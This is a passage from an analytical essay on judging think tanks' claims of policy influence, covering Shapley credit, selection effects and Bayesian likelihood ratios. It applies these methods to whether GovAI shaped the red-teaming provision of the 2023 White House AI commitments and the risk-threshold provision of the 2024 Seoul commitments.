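The official completes the provision in four of the six orders, so the official gets 67% of the credit and each institute gets 17%. The simple rule would give the official 100% and the institutes nothing. The next table compares the two rules in this case and two others.

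| What the provision needed | Simple credit: official, A, B | Simple total | Shapley credit: official, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official and either institute | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| All three actors | 100%, 100%, 100% | 300% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Any one of the three | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

When the provision needed all three actors, each can truthfully say that it wouldn't exist without them, but their claims can't be added together. If each actor spent $200,000, each can report one provision for $200,000. A funder that paid for all three and added up their reports would count three provisions for $600,000, when it had bought only one. *Shapley Values: An Introductory Example*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Shapley values largely because they always add up to the total and so help to prevent double counting.

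But the Shapley value doesn't show whether the provision depended on any one actor, which an influence claim is supposed to establish. Each of three actors gets a 33% share both when the provision needed all three and when any one of them would have been enough.

The shares also depend on how the assessor counts actors. If the assessor counts the official as two people who both had to agree, each institute's share falls from 17% to 8%, although the research is the same. If there is one official and ten institutes made the same proposal, the official gets 91% and each institute less than 1%. An institute can therefore raise its share by leaving other institutes off the list.

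Calculating a Shapley value still requires counterfactuals, because the assessor has to know what every possible group of actors would have achieved. Three actors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and the 16 companies at Seoul alone form 65,536. Nobody observed more than one of these. For the AI commitments, a Shapley value would be a precise number based mostly on guesses, so an assessor who reports one should also publish their assumptions about which actors were needed.

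A funder can't use either rule for dividing past credit to decide whether to pay for similar work in future. Suppose two institutes each have an independent 50% chance of getting their proposal to the official in time, and she will adopt whichever she sees. Funding one gives a 50% chance of the provision, and funding both gives 75%. When the funder has to decide, the second institute therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of the provision, even though one of the two will have been unnecessary if both proposals arrive.

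## Correcting for selective evidence and for the interest in claiming credit

A funder deciding which institute to pay usually learns about past work from stories the institutes chose to tell. This produces a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing cases or evidence because they show influence. Even if every document in such a story is genuine, the conclusion can be wrong because nobody counted the failed attempts or the papers whose proposals matched no policy.

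### Where selection enters

Evaluators mostly study successes. In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and grassroots work, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of limits on carbon emissions followed much the same strategy for over a decade, with help from Al Gore and his Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck, and noted that most campaigns end like the one on carbon. An evaluator who looked only at the health campaign would probably credit its strategy for the law.

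The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine British universities' public funding, asks them to submit a few case studies in each subject, describing research that had an effect outside academia. These counted for 20% of the result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. Universities submitted almost 7,000 in 2014, and the assessors placed 84% of the work in the top two grades. Universities chose their best examples, so the grades don't show how often British research has an effect. King's College London and the company Digital Science analysed 6,679 of the case studies in 2015 and counted more than 3,700 different routes from research to impact. The count shows how varied the successes were, but not which routes usually work, because the collection leaves out research that took the same routes and failed.

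Selection also affects testimony. Suppose 40 people took part in a negotiation and 8 of them think an institute's work mattered. If the institute suggests 10 people to interview and includes all 8, then 80% of interviewees will credit it, compared with 20% of all participants.

Timing is the hardest form of selection to see because it results from good practice. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) interviewed staff at 16 think tanks around the world on behalf of the Global Public Policy Institute, itself a think tank in Germany. They advise think tanks to talk to policymakers regularly, check that governments can carry out a proposal, and watch for upcoming decisions. An institute that follows this advice will often recommend what officials already want. Suppose officials will adopt 30% of the measures under discussion, whatever anyone publishes. An institute that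 recommends ten at random will see about three adopted. If it learns which measures officials favour and recommends ten that each have a 70% chance of adoption, it will see about seven adopted without having influenced any.

### Sixty papers and one match

The effect of picking the best match from many papers is easier to calculate. Befani put the probability of finding matching text at 0.50 if the research influenced the policy and 0.05 if it didn't. If an assessor chooses one paper in advance and it matches the provision, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 0.50 probability of influence to 0.91.

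Now suppose an institute has 60 outputs, and somebody compares all of them with the provision and reports only that there was a match. Each unrelated output still has a 5% chance of a strong match by accident. The chance of at least one accidental match is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

If one of the outputs did influence the provision, that output has a 50% chance of matching, and the other 59 can still match by accident. The chance of at least one match is then:

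1 − (0.50 × 0.95^59) = 0.976

The likelihood ratio is 0.976 ÷ 0.954, or 1.02, so the match raises the probability of influence from 0.50 to only 0.506.

The matching passage is still ten times more likely if that particular paper influenced the provision than if it did not, but the paper's prior should no longer be 0.50. If there is a 50% chance that one of 60 equally plausible outputs had an influence, each has a prior of less than 1%, and a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to about 8%. The same correction follows from Fairfield and Charman's rule that a hypothesis contrived to fit the facts should start with a low prior.

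The 95% figure holds only if accidental matches are independent. Matches from one institute rarely are, because the same people write its outputs and repeat their ideas. If the 60 outputs contain only ten separate ideas, and outputs with the same idea always match or fail together, the chance of an accidental match falls to 40% and the likelihood ratio rises to 1.7, which is still far below 10. The expected number of accidental matches is three either way.

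Checking outputs against more provisions produces more accidental matches. Comparing 60 outputs with the eight numbered undertakings of the Seoul commitments gives 480 pairs. At the same 5% rate, about 24 of these would match by accident, and an institute could present them as evidence of its influence.

Several matches with the same provision may be better evidence than one. With 60 independent outputs, seven or more would match by accident only about 3% of the time. But if the institute repeated one popular idea in seven papers, a single coincidence would produce all seven matches.

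The assessor could instead require a rarer kind of match. To keep the overall chance of an accidental match at 5% or less, the chance for each output must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 1 in 1,200, and few phrases in a short pledge are that distinctive. This threshold comes from the Bonferroni correction, which works even if the outputs aren't independent.

### Fixing the list and reporting the misses

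It is usually better to decide what to compare before comparing anything. For a claim about a pledge, the assessor can proceed as follows:

1. List every provision, including those the institute never wrote about.
2. List the institute's proposals from documents that predate the pledge, and merge repetitions.
3. Define a match, with an example of a near miss that doesn't count.
4. Choose the pairs on which the influence claim depends, and give a dated copy of the lists to someone outside the project.
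5. Publish all the results, including proposals that the pledge ignored and provisions that the institute hadn't proposed.

Readers need the misses to compare the institute's success rate with its rivals'.

In May 2023, two months before the White House pledge, GovAI surveyed experts on 50 statements about good practice. The survey is a convenient list because nobody could have written the statements to fit the pledge's final text. But 50 statements and eight undertakings make 400 pairs, so the assessor still has to choose the relevant statement before reading the pledge. That is difficult now, since anyone qualified to assess the pledge has probably read it.

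Even with a fixed list, somebody has to judge whether two passages match, and people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already believe (confirmation bias). Small errors in the same direction compound quickly, even when each judgement looks reasonable on its own. Suppose ten emails are worthless as evidence, with a true likelihood ratio of 1, but a sympathetic evaluator gives each of them 1.3. Together they multiply the odds by almost 14 and raise the probability of influence from 0.50 to 0.93. A hostile evaluator who gives each email 0.77 would lower it to 0.07.

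The assessor can reduce this bias by removing names and dates from the institute's proposals, mixing them with proposals from other organisations, and giving them to someone who doesn't know which institute is making the claim. If that person matches the institute's proposals to the pledge no more often than the other organisations' proposals, the resemblance isn't evidence for the institute's claim. A second evaluator could also use the same files to build the best case for a rival explanation.

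### What grantees, funders and evaluators gain

Think tanks have practical reasons to claim influence. Bressan and Hoxtell found that much of the pressure to quantify impact came from funders, who increasingly ask about "return on investment" and "value for money". Think tanks usually respond with what they can count, such as publications and website visits. One interviewee warned that such figures encourage staff to "game the system" with activities that merely look like impact. Another said that some researchers claim influence over a decision because they were in the room when officials made it.

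Bressan and Hoxtell give the example of a think tank that organised a debate with one of the less popular candidates in a local election, who then won. They conclude that the think tank couldn't take full credit, because it had no evidence that the debate was the main reason for the win. The evidence it had wouldn't justify partial credit either.

Another think tank asks its staff to rate each of their meetings and publications by whether it gave the intended audience new knowledge, changed its attitude or changed its behaviour. The team admits that these ratings are subjective. Only one of the 16 think tanks had ever hired an external evaluator, and only once. Bressan and Hoxtell heard of no case in which a funder had arranged an external evaluation, so funders who demand evidence of impact apparently seldom pay anyone to verify it.

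Their own proposals don't entirely solve the problem. One of their indicators, the "induction of policy influence", is for cases with no direct evidence where "attribution is reasonable", so a think tank that applies it to itself decides whether its own claim is reasonable.

The German development ministry funded the study, and Bressan and Hoxtell acknowledge that, as think tank employees, they assume think tanks can do good. Their evidence of exaggeration is fairly credible because it reflects badly on their own profession. But 16 sets of interviews can't show how common exaggeration is, and they give the think tanks' side of their relationship with funders, who also have interests.

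A foundation employee who recommended a grant wants it to have worked, and can repeat the grantee's claim to the foundation's board, which is one way credit comes to be counted twice. A commissioned evaluator depends on the client for files and introductions, and may hope for another contract. It helps if someone other than the organisation being evaluated pays for the evaluation, and if the contract lets the evaluator publish an unfavourable result.

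Teles and Schmitt want evaluators to stop organisations from taking credit for other people's work or for good luck. They doubt that anyone can evaluate a single advocacy project reliably, so they advise funders to judge all their grants together over a long period. This corrects for much of the selective evidence, because the failures are counted too. If a funder makes 40 grants and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, about two will look successful, and a report on those two alone would make the funder seem very good at choosing grants.

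They go further and suggest evaluating organisations' ability to adapt rather than particular campaigns. That may be a sensible way to award grants, but it doesn't show where a provision came from. It also relies on evaluators with strong networks of trust among the main participants. Such evaluators know more than outsiders, but they may be evaluating friends.

### The case for bolder claims

People who advise think tanks disagree about how cautious think tanks should be in claiming influence. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) argues that think tanks overstate their influence because it attracts funders and staff. It lists cases in which prominent think tanks failed to stop a policy, including Brexit and the merger of Britain's development and foreign ministries. In Peru, schools stayed closed for two years during the pandemic, although former directors of two leading think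 tanks ran the education ministry for most of that time and so gave researchers more access than most will ever have.

This list is also selective, since it consists of defeats. It even includes the 2017 attempt to repeal the American health reform, which several think tanks opposed and which failed in the Senate. More broadly, the article proposes judging think tanks by their usefulness, for example in supplying evidence, training future officials or giving opponents a place to talk. An institute can do all of this without having influenced any particular provision.

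A year later, On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) argued for bolder claims. It draws on interviews with dozens of ministers, researchers and civil society leaders about the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body at the World Health Organization. Many said confidently that the Alliance had made a difference and named policies it had helped to strengthen. The writer had long regarded attribution as "a mirage" but now argues that if diverse and well-informed insiders agree that an organisation was instrumental, their agreement is evidence of impact. A colleague suggested that one credible source can be enough.

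Some influence leaves few documents, especially when an organisation spends twenty years training people and connecting them. Insiders who remember what a ministry could do before that work began know something that no archive records. An evaluator who accepts only controlled comparisons will find no influence in such cases, even if there was some.

However, the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how "diverse" the interviewees were. They credited the Alliance's grants and connections with advancing careers, and some of them had probably benefited themselves. To use invented numbers, suppose beneficiaries praise an organisation 90% of the time when it made a difference and 60% of the time when it didn't. Their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If people with no ties to the organisation praise it 50% and 10% of the time, the ratio is 5. One outsider's praise could easily be stronger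 evidence than praise from several grateful insiders. Many interviewees also said that the changes wouldn't have happened without the Alliance, but insiders can only guess about that. On Think Tanks notes that the interviews weren't part of an evaluation. It also sells advice to think tanks, so it has an interest in this debate.

The Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, published an essay telling them to stop worrying about tracing their precise impact. The essay describes a session where South Asian researchers talked easily about the policy problems they worked on, but resorted to counting papers and events when the discussion turned to measuring impact. It recommends that think tanks describe their relationships, the meetings they attend and how they influence the way officials think. This would make their reports more informative, but it would also reward them for showing that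 they have access to officials. The essay also mentions that some think tanks are afraid to claim impact they can't attribute precisely, so not all are inclined to exaggerate.

Funders also want different kinds of evidence. On Think Tanks reports, based on interviews with funders, that those with an open political identity rely on insiders' opinions and long acquaintance, while those that see themselves as technical or research funders prefer frameworks and indicators. An assessor could ask an institute what it told each funder about the same policy and look for differences.

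### GovAI's annual reports

An annual report mixes statements of very different evidential value, so it helps to sort them into outputs (what the organisation produced), access, use and effects (how a policy differed as a result).

The table sorts the main statements in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, which covers the period of the White House pledge and most of the preparation for Seoul.

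| Statement | Category | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote or contributed to over 60 outputs | Output | Which ones predate the policy and concern the provision |
| Policymakers in the EU and UK widely received the expert survey | Access | Who received it and when, and whether any American official did |
| Staff wrote memos for UK policymakers and went on secondment to the science and technology department | Access | The memos, and what the secondees worked on |
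| Witnesses cited a paper on regulating advanced AI in testimony to Congress | Access | Evidence that legislators used the paper |
| A report on open-source models is the basis of a forthcoming OECD report | Use | Which ideas the OECD adopted |
| Negotiations on the EU's AI Act included a reference to the same report | Use | Who referred to it, and for what purpose |
| Lennart Heim's work on computing hardware "has shaped AI policy" in the US and UK | Effect | A named policy, and what it would otherwise have been |

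The only explicit claim of influence appears in a farewell to a departing researcher, where readers expect generosity. The report's accounts of research and policy work contain no claim of a role in the White House commitments. The Senate testimony came a few days after the commitments, so it can't have contributed to them.

The total of over 60 outputs also needs care. The report lists 37 publications, reports and working papers, and reaches about 60 only by including policy advice, opinion articles and blog posts. Two of the posts describe what its visiting fellows had worked on. With 37 outputs, the chance of at least one accidental match is still 85%. Many of the outputs also have authors from other organisations. The paper on regulating advanced AI has 24 authors, so several institutions could list it as their own.

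GovAI had published papers on the spread of AI capabilities as computing becomes more efficient, and on requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. The report suggests influence without claiming it by calling these "measures now being explored by the US government". It links to an executive order of January 2021, which told officials to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies more than two years before GovAI's paper came out. The paper may have helped to adapt the idea to AI, but the government was already interested. The report also says that another paper "proved timely" and that GovAI wanted to "stay ahead of shifting policy priorities". This is sensible planning for a research body, but it means that research can resemble policy without having influenced it.

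GovAI depended on a few donors. The largest, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was about to cover most of its costs for two years. GovAI's report thanks donors and invites new ones, so it is partly a fundraising document. Given that, most of its claims are quite modest. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) is bolder, calling the EU's AI Act a milestone that "we helped shape". The Act has 113 articles, so a claim to have helped shape it would be very hard to refute.

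GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that leading AI companies' voluntary frameworks drew on the work and expertise of GovAI's researchers. This claim of use is its most relevant statement. GovAI also reports that it attended the Seoul summit, which is a form of access, and that it advised companies "in the wake of" their promise to write safety frameworks. Advice given after the promise can't have caused it, but may have changed how companies kept it. Only a contribution to a framework that a company drafted before the summit could support a claim that GovAI influenced the Seoul text.

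The 2024 report also includes a claim about the effect of training. In a survey, former fellows estimated that three months at GovAI had increased their future impact by an average of 50%. They were judging a programme that had helped their own careers, and nobody asked comparable people who hadn't attended.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mainly describes outputs and access, including feedback to companies on their frameworks and secondments to the OECD. Its strongest example of access is Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models. That role put him much closer to the text than any meeting would have, but an assessor would still have to trace particular wording to him and to GovAI's research. GovAI's spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. A larger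 staff may well have more influence, but it will also write more papers, and more of them will match later policies by chance.

Verbs such as "informed" and "drew on" can mean anything from reading a summary to copying a paragraph. It is safest to put each statement that uses them in the lowest category that fits until a document shows more.

### Hidden and exaggerated influence

Some organisations understate what they do. Bressan and Hoxtell report that researchers in certain countries avoid meeting officials because being seen with them could damage the researchers' reputation for independence. Others hold confidential discussions that they can't report. The think tank whose staff rate their own impact hadn't worked out how to record such meetings. Readership figures can also understate influence. One interviewee described a two-year project whose recommendations few people read on publication,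 but which the incoming Biden administration adopted. That account comes from the think tank itself, so it needs checking like any other self-reported claim.

Organisations may also use modest language for legal reasons. GovAI's American arm is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which restricts lobbying for legislation. This gives such charities a reason to write that they "inform" policymakers, even when they hope to persuade them. The restriction doesn't cover voluntary pledges by companies, but an organisation may use the same cautious wording for all its work.

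An organisation's silence is therefore weak evidence against influence. Suppose organisations claim credit for a policy 60% of the time when they influenced it and 10% of the time when they didn't. Silence then lowers the probability of influence from 50% to 31%. If confidentiality reduces those rates to 20% and 5%, silence lowers it only to 46%.

Critics sometimes exaggerate an organisation's influence more than the organisation does. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had paid, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its headline was that a "billionaire-backed network" of advisers had taken over Washington. Critics feared the fellows were directing attention towards speculative catastrophes and towards rules that would favour large companies. Defenders of such fellowships see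 them as a way to supply expertise that government lacks.

Paid fellows working in government offices are good evidence of access. Taking over Washington would be an effect, and proving it would require showing which provision changed, what the fellows did to change it, and what their offices would have written without them, just as a think tank's own claim would. Critics have reasons to skip these questions, because a powerful opponent makes a better story and a stronger case for action. On Think Tanks observes that think tanks and their detractors spread stories of influence equally. When both sides agree that an institute is powerful, that is weaker evidence than it seems, since both gain from saying so.

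Still, the objection to private funding doesn't depend on proving an effect, because people can reasonably want to know who pays a congressional adviser even if the adviser changes nothing. The funding also matters to an assessor because Open Philanthropy supported both GovAI and the fellowships. If a fellow and a GovAI paper recommended the same measure, they might not be independent sources. The fellow could have learned of it from GovAI, or Open Philanthropy could have funded both because it already liked the idea.

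## Assessing two provisions of the 2023 and 2024 AI commitments

Two provisions look especially like GovAI's work. One is the promise in the White House pledge of July 2023 to carry out internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system to find out what harm it could do. The other is the promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The resemblance is a reason to examine these provisions, but choosing them for it creates a selection effect. An assessor who had picked the promise to watermark AI-generated images, also in the White House pledge, would have found nothing like it in GovAI's survey of 50 practices.

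### The operative words

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the first pledge. Its first undertaking commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They must develop a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope", draw on independent experts, and give significant attention to five listed kinds of risk. The scope is limited to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

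A fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the promise as "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The fact sheet doesn't use the word "red-teaming", and the full text of the undertaking doesn't use the words "before their release". An institute could therefore get a closer match by choosing the version that suits it. The full text is better for comparison because it sets out the companies' promises in detail.

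In the Seoul text, each company commits to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must set them with input from trusted outsiders, such as its home government, and explain how it chose them. It must also check whether a model has crossed them and monitor how close it is. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all", a phrase the UK government also quoted in its announcement. A footnote lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors.

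METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy of this kind by December 2025. This count bears on whether companies kept these promises, but it does not help identify who thought of the provision.

### Who drafted the texts

A search of press reports and official pages found no account of who drafted the White House text. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the Biden administration had "brokered" the safeguards, but named no author. The White House fact sheet mentions the May meeting with four chief executives, a later cybersecurity meeting that the companies had asked for, and a June meeting between President Biden and AI experts in San Francisco. It also lists 20 governments the administration consulted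 about the commitments, including the UK and South Korea. It gives no details of what anyone asked to change. The official pages on the Seoul text don't name a drafter either.

The scope paragraph of the White House text names Claude 2, which Anthropic released on 11 July 2023. Either somebody was still editing the paragraph in the last ten days before the announcement, or Anthropic had told the drafters about the model in advance. We can't rule out a paper from early July as an influence on its date alone, although the drafters had probably settled most of the substance by then.

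### GovAI's work before the two texts

The earliest relevant event is a one-day workshop in February 2023 on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anne le Roux organised it with Steven Adler and Jade Leung of OpenAI. Le Roux had been GovAI's head of partnerships and left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. The public record doesn't show whether she was still at GovAI at the time of the workshop. In either case, a current or recent GovAI employee was discussing such tests with future signatories five months before the pledge.

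GovAI ran its expert survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and published the results that month. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 practices and received 51 responses. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. GovAI also held a workshop on the practices on 5 May, the day after the White House meeting with chief executives. Participants asked how companies should define thresholds and adjust them over time, but left the question to future research.

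*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind and published later in May, lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for and recommends pausing or delaying training if the results are worrying enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in early July, proposes four minimum safety standards: companies should assess risks, engage outside experts such as red-teamers, follow set rules on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and keep monitoring it after deployment.

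GovAI also lists a response to a request for information from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the survey's lead author helped write. Responses were due by 7 July, two weeks before the pledge. Many other organisations responded, so this shows that GovAI's views could have reached the White House, but not that anyone drafting the pledge read them.

The table shows who wrote the three publications. The companies counted are those that signed the White House pledge.

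| Publication | Authors | From GovAI | From signatory companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, May 2023 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | 21 | 2 | 13 |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had ten co-authors who worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. This makes it much easier to show that the paper's ideas reached the companies in time to influence the commitments, but it also makes it hard to tell which way the ideas travelled. Any of these co-authors could have brought an idea from the paper into the negotiations, or their company's existing practice into the paper.

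The survey has this problem too, even though only GovAI staff wrote it. Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from what companies were already doing or planning, and 25 of their respondents worked at AI companies. Those respondents agreed with the statements more strongly on average than academics or people from non-profit organisations did. If the pledge resembles the survey, it may be because both reflect the companies' existing practices and plans.

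Career moves further complicate attribution. Allan Dafoe, the last-named author of the DeepMind paper, founded GovAI, and Leung used to work there. Some of the ideas they took to their new employers may have come from GovAI. A claim about GovAI's influence should therefore specify whether it covers former staff. The two claims assessed below exclude them, because otherwise GovAI could take credit for anything its alumni did.

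### The red-teaming claim and its rivals

A testable version of the first claim is that GovAI's survey, or a paper its staff co-wrote, reached someone with power over the White House text before 21 July 2023, and that the first undertaking would otherwise have omitted either the requirement for outside testers or some of the specific risks it names.

The main rival explanation is that companies promised what they were already doing. Schuett and colleagues themselves describe red-teaming as a common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The promise of outside testing therefore required little new from at least two of the seven signatories.

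Officials could also have taken the idea from their own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. NIST's risk framework of January 2023 is a less likely source. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the pledges correspond with the framework. The pledge names it, but in the undertaking on sharing information, not the one on red-teaming. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien on GovAI's blog, also observes that the pledge gave national security more prominence than the framework did. The framework could explain why the pledge covers risk testing in general, but not why it emphasises weapons and hacking.

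### Comparing the lists of risks

The promise of outside testing is too common to help identify GovAI's influence, so the list of five risks is more useful. The table compares the list with the nine capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and with tests that companies had already run or described.

| Risk in the White House text | Capability in the DeepMind-led paper | Earlier company practice |
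|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Weapons acquisition | Testers checked whether GPT-4 could buy certain chemicals |
| Cyber capabilities | Cyber-offence | Testers checked GPT-4's hacking skills |
| Interaction with other systems and tool use | No separate entry | OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 has a section on interactions with other systems |
| Models copying themselves | Self-proliferation | The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Claude for this |
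| Societal risks such as bias | Outside the paper's scope | OpenAI's report covers bias |

Self-copying is the most interesting item because it was an unusual concern for a government document in 2023. The paper mentions it, but OpenAI's report, published two months earlier, describes a test of whether GPT-4 could set up copies of itself, so the item is not good evidence that the paper influenced the list. The report covers all five of the White House's risks, while the paper covers three. Six of the paper's nine capabilities, including deception and long-term planning, are missing from the White House list.

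The closest match in wording also points to OpenAI. The White House text asks testers to consider how AI could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" and then notes that such capabilities could have "useful defensive applications". A footnote by Anderljung and colleagues also mentions "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and then says that defenders might benefit more than attackers. An assessor would normally investigate two texts that make the same two points in the same order. However, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had already described testing the model's ability to help with vulnerability discovery, assessment and exploitation, and the point about defence is common in cybersecurity. The paper also has several OpenAI authors. Researchers often revise papers after release, so an assessor would have to check that the July version included the footnote.

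### How likely the red-teaming claim is

The prior should be well below 0.5. The experiment with Brazilian mayors suggested 0.25 for research that had reached the decision-maker. Nobody has shown that GovAI's work reached the drafters of the White House text, so 0.10 is a reasonable lower figure. The 0.25 figure already assumes access, so GovAI's submission to the White House doesn't count as further evidence.

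The similarity between the lists needs correcting for selection, because all three GovAI publications mention examples of dangerous capabilities and a match with any of them would have attracted attention. Suppose that an unusual item such as self-copying would appear on both lists 60% of the time if the paper had influenced the pledge and 30% of the time if it hadn't. For that paper alone, the likelihood ratio would be 2. For three publications, each with an independent 30% chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, if none had influenced the pledge, and 1 − (0.4 × 0.7²), or 0.80, if one had. The ratio would then be 1.2. It would fall to 1 if company practice made an accidental match as likely as a genuine one.

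In the next table, the probabilities are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI recommended outside red-teaming and the pledge includes it | 0.95 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.0–1.1 |
| A GovAI publication and the pledge share an unusual risk | 0.80–0.94 | 0.66–0.94 | 1.0–1.2 |
| No shared wording is distinctive of GovAI's publications | 0.70–0.90 | 0.98 | 0.7–0.9 |
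| GovAI claims no role in the pledge | 0.40–0.80 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.44–0.84 |

The last row uses the rates suggested earlier for how often organisations claim credit, with and without confidentiality. It also covers Ee and O'Brien's commentary, which reads as if outsiders wrote it. For instance, they say it is unclear why the companies left AI-generated text out of the watermarking promise. But their post represents only their own views, and colleagues could have known more, so it would be wrong to count it as separate evidence of GovAI's absence.

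At the midpoint of each range (the geometric mean, since these are ratios), the findings together multiply the odds by about 0.55. A prior of 0.10 then falls to 0.06, and a prior of 0.25 falls to 0.16. The probability is 0.03 with every figure at its least favourable value and 0.25 with every figure at its most favourable. On these figures, the claim has roughly a one in ten chance of being true, and the choice of prior changes the result more than any single finding does.

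This low figure is the probability that GovAI made a difference. It is considerably more likely that someone involved in the negotiations had read one of the papers and found it useful. The wider group of company staff and outside researchers developing these tests also quite likely influenced the list, but most of them did not work for GovAI.

### The thresholds claim and its rivals

The second claim is that GovAI's research or advice reached someone with power over the Seoul text before 21 May 2024, and that this made the thresholds provision stricter, more specific, earlier or differently worded than it would otherwise have been.

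*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by GovAI researchers, is the paper that most resembles the provision, but it appeared in June 2024, a month after the companies signed. The published version therefore can't have influenced the text, though a draft or a conversation could have. The acknowledgements list many people who gave input, so the ideas were probably circulating before June. GovAI also reports that risk thresholds were one focus of its work on regulation that year.

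GovAI's earlier publications contain parts of the provision. One of the survey's 50 statements was that companies should say publicly how much risk they are willing to take. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests that could track a model's progress as it approached "possible danger thresholds", which resembles the Seoul requirement to monitor how close a model is to a breach. The closest match is Anderljung and colleagues' proposal that a company should not deploy a model if it poses severe risks that "cannot be mitigated with sufficiently high confidence", and should consider deleting it. The Seoul text also rules out deployment when severe risks cannot be mitigated, and goes further by ruling out development.

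By May 2024, however, the rule could also have come from the frameworks three companies had published or from the UK government's October 2023 paper. A company that had already written its own thresholds had an interest in a pledge that required its competitors to do the same.

Officials are a strong candidate for the source of the wording. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says these cover capabilities that could pose "severe risks" without "appropriate mitigations". The companies' text is very similar, treating severe risks as intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". The same officials may well have worked on both documents. British safety regulators have also long used the word "intolerable", and nuclear inspectors were applying it in the 1980s to risks that no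 benefit could justify. GovAI's paper on thresholds cites research on risk criteria from safety engineering, so the paper and the officials could both have drawn on that tradition.

The provision's emphasis on risk is harder to attribute to the companies than the rest of it. METR found that every company policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do. The Seoul text instead starts from how much risk is tolerable and mentions capabilities only as one way of measuring risk. GovAI's June paper is about this distinction, so if GovAI influenced the provision, it most plausibly influenced this emphasis. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already rated models by level of risk, and British officials had their own reasons to think in terms of risk.

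### How likely the thresholds claim is

GovAI had much better access to the UK government than to the White House. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, mentions an expert workshop that GovAI held before the first summit. GovAI also had staff on secondment in the science and technology department, which was responsible for the summits. It mentions this work mainly in connection with the first summit and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and doesn't list what the secondees did.

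By the end of March 2024, GovAI had also published *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues. The paper proposed three goals for the Seoul summit: to build agreement on the need for progress in AI safety, to present what governments and companies had done since the first summit, and to begin a long-term plan for later ones. A pledge on thresholds would serve these goals, but so would many other outcomes.

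The table uses the same priors as before.

| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI staff had co-written a proposal to withhold models with severe, unmitigated risks | 0.95 | 0.73–0.95 | 1.0–1.3 |
| GovAI had staff on secondment in the responsible department | 0.60 | 0.30–0.60 | 1.0–2.0 |
| GovAI was working on risk thresholds at the time | 0.80 | 0.50–0.80 | 1.0–1.6 |
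| No shared wording is distinctive of GovAI's earlier publications | 0.70–0.90 | 0.98 | 0.7–0.9 |
| GovAI says companies' frameworks drew on its work, but claims no role in the text | 0.42 | 0.30–0.60 | 0.7–1.4 |

The secondments count as evidence here, unlike GovAI's submission to the White House, because a secondee can do more than deliver a paper. The third finding would be likely even if the claim were false, because GovAI published dozens of papers in this period, covering most of the subjects a safety pledge might include, and a summit on severe risks was itself a reason to write about thresholds.

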